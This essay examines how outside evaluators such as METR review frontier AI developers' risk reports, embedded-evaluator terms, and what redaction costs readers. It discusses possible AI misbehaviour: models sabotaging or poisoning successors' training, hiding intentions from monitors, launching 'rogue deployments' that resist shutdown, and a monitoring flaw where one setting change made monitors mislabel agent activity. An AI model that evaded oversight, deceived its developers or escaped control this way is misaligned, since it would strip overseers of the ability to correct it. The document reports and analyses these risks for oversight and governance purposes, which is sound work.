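METR describes its method most fully in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of "sabotage", meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

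Anthropic sent a small METR team the unredacted draft and its planned redactions. METR also received a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that METR's access was good enough to elicit the best performance Anthropic had seen.

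METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To test the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is weak confirmation.

The written follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No reader of the public version could have caught this. METR also received an explanation of Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model, but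 could not verify the figures.

METR judges each major claim in a report on three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the company explains its evidence clearly, or leaves gaps that it could easily fill.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim and is candid about how strong the evidence is.
- **Agreement:** whether METR believes the claim, given the report and everything else it knows.

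METR judges a report's conclusion separately from its argument, so it can agree with the conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. It also grades each problem as minor, significant or critical, where a critical problem would probably change the report's main conclusion. The 2025 review listed nine minor problems, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version of the review had listed 17 minor and six significant problems, but Anthropic fixed many of them before publication. This gave the public a better report, but readers could no longer see how good Anthropic's work had been without METR's help. In two of its 2026 reviews, METR addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports and directing readers to the review of the original.

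Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it balanced secrecy and openness reasonably, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, marked in the right places and justified. Only the redactions about computing power and the differences between models mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore know which part of the argument they cannot check, although they have to trust METR's account of the redactions.

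METR now puts a short redaction statement at the start of its reviews. According to the statement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

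In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence, but it existed only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished, so a review that relies on it cannot help anyone decide whether to release the model.

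METR was harsher about another Anthropic document from the same month, the automated research section of its risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a survey of 16 people. Even if 16 people chosen at random all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree (at 95% confidence). Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and one answer is about 6% of a sample of 16.

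METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's reasoning concentrated on full automation. METR argued that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced researchers entirely, and that this could be dangerous too.

If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. A company can therefore be right about a risk without having shown that it is right. This matters most for the next model, when the outside evidence may no longer be reassuring and the company may still be using the same survey.

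### The pilot Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and supervised AI. METR examined the companies' position between 16 February and 16 March instead of waiting for a model release, so the assessment could cover models that the public might never see.

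METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It judged that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

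METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions after their comments. This was a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements, in which companies reviewed and approved METR's evaluation reports.

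The companies kept other kinds of influence, which METR disclosed. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without mention. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected these decisions.

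METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions don't make them wrong. But a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing something it disliked, and a customer choosing between the four companies cannot learn which one's agents worried METR most.

### The terms announced in autumn 2026

The first embedded assessments were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

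In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited on 13 October in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

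Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had an established relationship with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any substantial changes.

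The fear of leaks has some basis. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably vet and monitor evaluators to reduce this risk, but the risk does not justify a right to approve evaluators' conclusions, because a conclusion can be embarrassing without containing any secret.

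Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal tools, along with company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, but the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

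OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. The terms for three of these arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | A team that OpenAI must approve, six weeks |
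| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Company's power over the text | Can require certain redactions | Can request redaction of confidential information | Can request redaction of non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

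Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the restrictions on the assessment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The public version of the report will therefore omit the findings that outsiders would have the most trouble getting elsewhere, although OpenAI has no veto over the report as a whole. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also rejects the description "employee-like" for its access.

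Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its working conditions as essential to the deal.

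METR will start its work at OpenAI by examining misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and it probably belongs in a separate category from a review written for the public.

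Payment also varies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. By 4 December Apollo had reported that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave it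 without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### What makes a review worth trusting

A favourable review is informative only if the evaluator would probably have objected to a worse company. Independence, access and freedom to publish each affect this likelihood differently.

In the earlier example, one developer in five has a risky model. If evaluators examine half of the safe developers and half of the risky ones, and endorse 90% of the safe models they see and 30% of the risky ones, an endorsement still lowers the estimated risk to 8% and an objection still raises it to 64%.

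If the evaluators fear losing their access and endorse 60% of the risky models, an endorsement is less reassuring and lowers the estimate only to 14%. If they are honest but the company can block publication, an endorsement is as informative as before, but readers never see the objections. Because readers can't distinguish a blocked objection from the absence of a review, their estimate rises only to 28% when nothing is published.

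An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One client's fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but it could determine whether a small nonprofit survives. Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator and whether the evaluator can be dismissed for an unwelcome result.

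Charnock and colleagues propose a useful benchmark for access: evaluators should see what the company's own staff would see when doing a similar assessment. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason not to, and should tell the evaluator the reason. Like a test with weak elicitation, an evaluator with poor access will find few problems whether the company is safe or dangerous.

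Outside reviewers are free to publish only if they have editorial control over their findings and the company has only a narrow right to redact them. Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports at least every quarter. They recommend that reviewers be able to take unresolved concerns to the board and, in serious cases, to the government. The company should then publish which recommendations it will follow, because otherwise a critical review can be published without changing anything.

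Finally, an evaluator should disclose the limits of its review, including what it asked for and did not get, who could change the text, and which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. This places little burden on the company and lets readers judge roughly how much to discount the review. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI refuses is the best current example. Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of the evidence as they can.

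### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) gives the most hostile answer. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a foundation backed by investors in Anthropic, although this claim relies on a guess about why another organisation passed the money on.

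METR's finances are probably the weaker part of this case, because it announced about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026 and could survive the loss of free computing. But it could not replace access to a company's unreleased models, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw that access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them.

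Another problem is that outside evaluators can be much smaller than the developers they assess. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators had more than a thousand records of what the agents did, could not query the model involved, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the structure, emphasis and tone of their report, though they said nothing else relevant to their conclusions was missing.

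METR can reply that it never claimed the role Gyges says it doesn't fill. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it has not intended to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight. Its record is a better defence, because it includes two disagreements with Anthropic that a captive evaluator could easily have avoided. METR told readers that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about an early-warning threshold.

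In all three of its reviews of Anthropic's 2025 and February 2026 reports, however, METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low, perhaps because the risk really was low. Readers have not yet seen what METR would do if it believed a partner's model was too dangerous to use, which is when social ties and the fear of exclusion would matter most.

### Access to employees

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their own blind spots. An employee may know which of the company's written procedures people ignore.

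Under the November terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees who may speak to Apollo, and Apollo can ask to speak to others. A clear list protects employees from accidentally breaking a rule. However, if an unlisted employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted employee who believes that management is hiding something therefore could not explain it to Apollo until management knew about the approach.

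## The case for publishing less

Evaluators and readers who ask a developer for more evidence are sometimes asking for information that could do harm if released. The main argument for caution is that a developer can publish a withheld detail later but can't take back a published one. A vendor can patch faulty software, but *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) warns that there may be no "patches" once certain kinds of dangerous knowledge have spread. If a developer is unsure how dangerous a detail is, waiting is usually the less harmful mistake.

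This argument applies only to information that could cause serious harm. Developers have other reasons for publishing less, and each applies to a different kind of information.

### Six grounds for withholding

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. In a report on whether a model can help people make weapons, this could be a laboratory protocol that the model wrote, or the prompts that got around its safeguards. In a report on the model's hacking ability, it could be an unpatched flaw and the code to exploit it. Hardly anyone wants developers to publish these. But a developer can remove the protocol and still publish details that would not help anyone grow a virus, such as how many novices took part in the trial, how many succeeded with and without the model, and which result would have triggered stronger safeguards.

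A company also has reason to withhold details of its own security, such as how it guards its model weights, isolates its test environments and monitors its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found while testing Anthropic's monitoring. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so publishing it before a fix would have given attackers something they were unlikely to find themselves. Once a company has fixed a flaw, it has much less reason to keep the details private. Even before then, it can usually disclose that a control failed and roughly how serious the failure was.

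Publishing a test can make it less useful, because the questions may end up in a model's training data. If a model can solve 40% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them, it will score about 55%. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), an Anthropic technical post, gives this as a reason for testing Mythos Preview on undiscovered software flaws, which it could not have memorised. Leaked capability questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, but leaked honesty or refusal questions could make it look safer than it is, which is worse. A developer therefore has good reason to keep most questions and the answer key private. It can still publish the number of questions, the scoring rule and a sample question that it then retires from the test.

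A detailed report can also speed up rival developers by revealing how a company trains its models. People who fear a race consider this a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since faster rivals leave everyone less time to prepare. Elicitation is the difficult case, because a good account of how testers got the most out of a model may also help a competitor build a better product. Yet Carlini and colleagues described their method in some detail. They gave the model a program in an isolated environment, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, separate agents searched the files, and a final agent checked the bug reports. Test scores and the reasons for a release decision reveal much less about how to build a model than an elicitation method does.

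Companies also worry about lawsuits. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 workshop where participants noted that plaintiffs could use the risks a company had identified and disclosed as evidence against it. In a voluntary system, companies can avoid this exposure by staying silent. That is a fair reason to keep legal advice and employees' names out of a report, but not to hide a known danger from the people exposed to it. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the legal and reputational risks of outside scrutiny. They also cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, so secrecy doesn't fully protect a company either.

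The last reason to publish less is that writing, checking and redacting a report takes staff time away from other safety work, and the staff involved are probably busiest just before a release. A company can reasonably skip polished explanations and any analysis it would do only for publication. It has a weaker excuse for omitting facts its staff already wrote down to make their own decision, such as the list of tests, the scores and the thresholds.

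### Withholding a model and withholding information about it

A developer decides separately whether to release a model and what to publish about it. It can withhold a model but describe it at length, or sell a model and publish very little about it, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

Even a good reason for withholding a model often does not justify withholding information about it. Attackers cannot use a model while it is unavailable, so many facts about its abilities are less hazardous to publish. Outsiders cannot test it either, so they depend more on the developer's account. A detailed report is therefore more important when a release is restricted.

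### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages, leaving time between releases to study misuse. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in November.

OpenAI's decision not to release its full language model "rankled many in the AI community", according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, because other researchers needed the code and detailed training information to replicate the results. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

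The staged release of GPT-2 did produce some evidence. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The two next-largest versions scored 6.72 and 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the full model's small gain over the next-largest version made it more inclined to release the full model. Other partners found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

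OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2 by November. That result would be expected whether the model was harmless or the precautions had worked, so it does not settle whether the delay was wise. But withholding a model protects the public only until somebody else builds and releases a similar one, and the delay probably gained little time. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

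### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more specific evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws and could write working attacks for some of them. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave a limited set of partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* lists the partners as major technology, cybersecurity and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said its safety framework had not required the restriction.

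Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview, a separate report on the risk of the model acting against its developer, and the technical post by Carlini and colleagues. According to the post, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working attacks using flaws in the Firefox browser, while Claude Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. The post also explains, almost line by line, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely. OpenBSD's developers had already patched it.

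Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and Anthropic withheld their details. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of documents describing various unpatched flaws and attacks. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and it changes if even one word of the document changes. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Anthropic promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

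The hashes prevent Anthropic from rewriting its evidence later, and readers can count any documents it fails to release. The hashes do not prove that the documents are accurate, or that the flaws Anthropic chose to include are typical of what the model finds.

Experts mostly accepted the decision to restrict Mythos. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), that it "sounds necessary to me". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back as a general precaution because it did not know what GPT-2 might do. With Mythos, the danger was that anyone with a credit card could obtain attacks on almost all the world's important software.

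Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, calls the restriction "evidence of seriousness" but objects that the public received very little information to judge it by. The essay compares Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel and mainly criticizes Anthropic for not publishing how often the model reported nonexistent flaws. A model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them, so it is less dangerous in the hands of a novice.

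Anthropic published some relevant evidence. Most of the flaws in its post are errors in how a program uses memory, which an automatic tool can reliably confirm. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But the model had already filtered out reports it judged false or minor, and Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe of the rest. The 89% therefore applies only to the reports that reached human reviewers. Anthropic could have published the number of reports at each stage without identifying any unpatched flaw.

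Schneier and Lie also object that a private company decided alone which critical software to defend first. They want independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Wider access would help specialists in hospital equipment or industrial controls, which Anthropic's staff may know little about. But it would also give more people a chance to leak or misuse the model. Publishing the performance figures would be much less risky.

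By late June 2026, Anthropic had announced a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It said it used two configurations because of the model's powerful capabilities.

### What expert surveys show

Schuett and colleagues sent their 2023 survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. One optional statement was that companies should publish the results or summaries of their internal risk assessments, with a justification for accepting the remaining risk, unless this would "unduly reveal proprietary information or itself produce significant risk". Of the 37 people who answered, 32 agreed and one disagreed.

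That is strong support for publication as a default, but the exception is broad. Someone who would redact one paragraph and someone who would redact almost everything could both agree with the statement. Fifty of the 51 experts also agreed that companies should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it.

Company employees seemed at least as willing to publish risk assessments as the other respondents. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), employees averaged 1.65 and the others 1.17. Employees were less supportive of notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, averaging 0.55 against 1.23. The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant. Employees may also have given their own views rather than those of their companies' lawyers.

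*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found a similar preference for norms over rules. Respondents thought institutions should encourage, but not require, researchers to share various aspects of their work. Those who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review before publication.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts, only 7.9% of them from industry, on 27 safety measures. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce the risk. But the measure was disclosure to "relevant stakeholders", which need not include the public. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. The survey therefore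 supports disclosure outside the company, but gives little guidance on how much companies should publish voluntarily.

### Between publication and silence

Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that researchers already make such choices, since few publish everything needed to run their systems. Biotechnology and computer security have established procedures for restricting potentially harmful research.

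The simplest arrangement is a summary or full report with marked redactions. Readers can see that something is missing and roughly where it belongs in the argument. For its report on Mythos Preview's alignment risks, Anthropic planned to ask every internal and external reviewer of the unredacted version whether the redactions were appropriate.

Delayed publication suits temporary hazards, such as an unpatched flaw, but it needs a deadline and a clear event that starts the clock. For example, Anthropic's policy at the time of Mythos called for it to publish a discussion of a model's risks within 30 days of some internal deployments, and immediately upon a public deployment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably missed its deadline, partly because giving a few outside customers early access may have counted as a public deployment.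 That conclusion depends on how one reads the policy, which makes the deadline hard for outsiders to enforce.

Reports to governments can include information that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes two levels of access. Only governments would receive details of training runs and other commercially sensitive development work. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

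*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring companies to give approved government bodies test results from before and after they add safeguards. The first set shows what an attacker could obtain by defeating the safeguards, and the second shows what the safeguards achieve. Either set alone can mislead. The paper also calls for minimum standards for public reports, which it found were often too vague to inform policy.

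The usefulness of a report to government depends on the officials who read it. Kolt and colleagues think recipients need strong information security, technical expertise, the authority to act and independence, and acknowledge that governments will need time to develop these. When a report is confidential, the public also cannot tell whether anyone raised an objection. Giving evaluators private access can partly solve this problem if they are free to publish their conclusions.

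### A test for a justified redaction

Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Together with the criteria that METR (2026) applied to the redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, this suggests a test with five conditions:

- The developer names the harm that publication could cause.
- It removes only what would cause that harm.
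- It marks the place where it removed something.
- It states how the missing material affects the conclusion.
- Someone independent has seen the original and can comment publicly on the redaction.

Anthropic's treatment of the unpatched flaws meets most of these conditions. The harm is that someone could attack the software before it has a patch, and the hashes mark at least some of the missing documents. Carlini and colleagues also explained that withholding the details made their claims harder for readers to check. Anthropic meets the last condition least well, because it paid the contractors who checked the reports. The people responsible for each program see its flaws, but it isn't their job to judge whether Anthropic withheld too much. Withholding the false-alarm rate fails the first condition, since it's hard to name any attack that publishing it would make easier.

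METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is an example of the fourth condition. When a reader asked about redactions, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list was three lines long and revealed nothing sensitive.

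Some redactions cannot fully meet every condition. If a developer removes one name from a list of viruses, the position of the gap may reveal the name. The developer can instead say that the section contains a redaction, without showing where, and let the independent reader confirm the reason. A developer may also need to describe the harm in general terms, though "security reasons" is too general, because it could apply to almost anything in a report.

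### When commercial secrecy passes as safety

Critics reply that companies can use safety to justify secrets they would have kept anyway. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* warns that an organisation may withhold results, or show them only to chosen colleagues and journalists, as a marketing strategy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a company promises to publish information about its evaluations while minimising information hazards and protecting "commercially sensitive information". If the company later removes a paragraph, readers cannot tell from this promise whether it did so to avoid a hazard or to protect commercial information.

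Developers sometimes have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold information, since a training method may be valuable to a rival and dangerous if a careless rival uses it. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, and forcing them to publish every method could discourage them from reporting voluntarily at all. But a commercial loss doesn't endanger the public, so readers may reasonably demand a stronger justification for withholding safety evidence to protect revenue than to prevent an attack.

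Readers can look for signs that a safety reason for withholding information is a pretext. A company may publish its model's successes at a dangerous task but withhold the failures, even though the successes would be more useful to an attacker. It may show customers or investors material it calls too hazardous for independent researchers. Or it may keep a detail secret long after the hazard has passed, for example after a flaw has been patched everywhere. None of these signs proves bad faith, since staff may have forgotten to revisit an old redaction.

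When a developer withholds material as an "information hazard", nobody outside the company can verify that claim without seeing the material. Developers could state whether they made each redaction for security, commercial or legal reasons, and let an independent reviewer check the stated reasons against the unredacted text.

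## What redaction costs the reader: Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A redacted report may still include most of what matters, or it may leave readers more confident than the full version would. People who have only the public version can't tell which, so judging the effect of the redactions fairly requires someone who has also seen the private one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good case because METR read the private version. In October and November, METR published how far it agreed with the company and how the material missing from the public version had affected its own view.

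### What the public version concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of 15 July. These included Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic used only internally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights two of Anthropic's figures for Model 2. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A reader who had only the first figure would probably have underestimated how much Model 2 could speed up AI research.

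Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. (Misalignment, roughly, is processing inside a model that a fully informed, reasonable person would object to and that could affect what the model does.) For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic broke the risk into three parts:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

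The argument relies heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight. The lack of observed serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it only if the models can't hide it. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false. Its claims together implied a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain.

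Even readers of the whole public document could not check much of this. Mowshowitz found two supporting claims especially hard to judge from outside. One draws on Anthropic's experience of deliberately training models to be misaligned, and the other on the training processes used for Mythos 5 and Model 2.

Anthropic also assessed the risk from automated research, which is that AI speeds up research so much that power shifts suddenly or people lose control of the technology. It rated this risk "low" too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, Anthropic seemed noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

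The public version included embarrassing admissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic admitted that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on these chats. It also described a case in which AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a training run that had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Because a company redacting whatever embarrassed it would have removed these admissions first, they are fair evidence that Anthropic had other reasons for its redactions. But they don't rule out that the withheld material was worse. Mowshowitz found the document moderately reassuring on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

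### METR's October review

METR's first review, published on 20 October, gave outsiders some evidence about that assumption. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR kept all its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

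METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

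The redaction left Anthropic's overall rating intact but made its safeguards look better to the public than to a reader with the full text. Suppose the public evidence persuades one reader that monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm from misalignment, while another, who has seen the withheld examples, estimates 50%. Under Anthropic's own formula, the second reader expects five times as much harm to get through. Both may still call the risk low as long as the models can't do much damage. They will disagree much more about the next model, because its expected harm will be greater and the monitoring may be no better.

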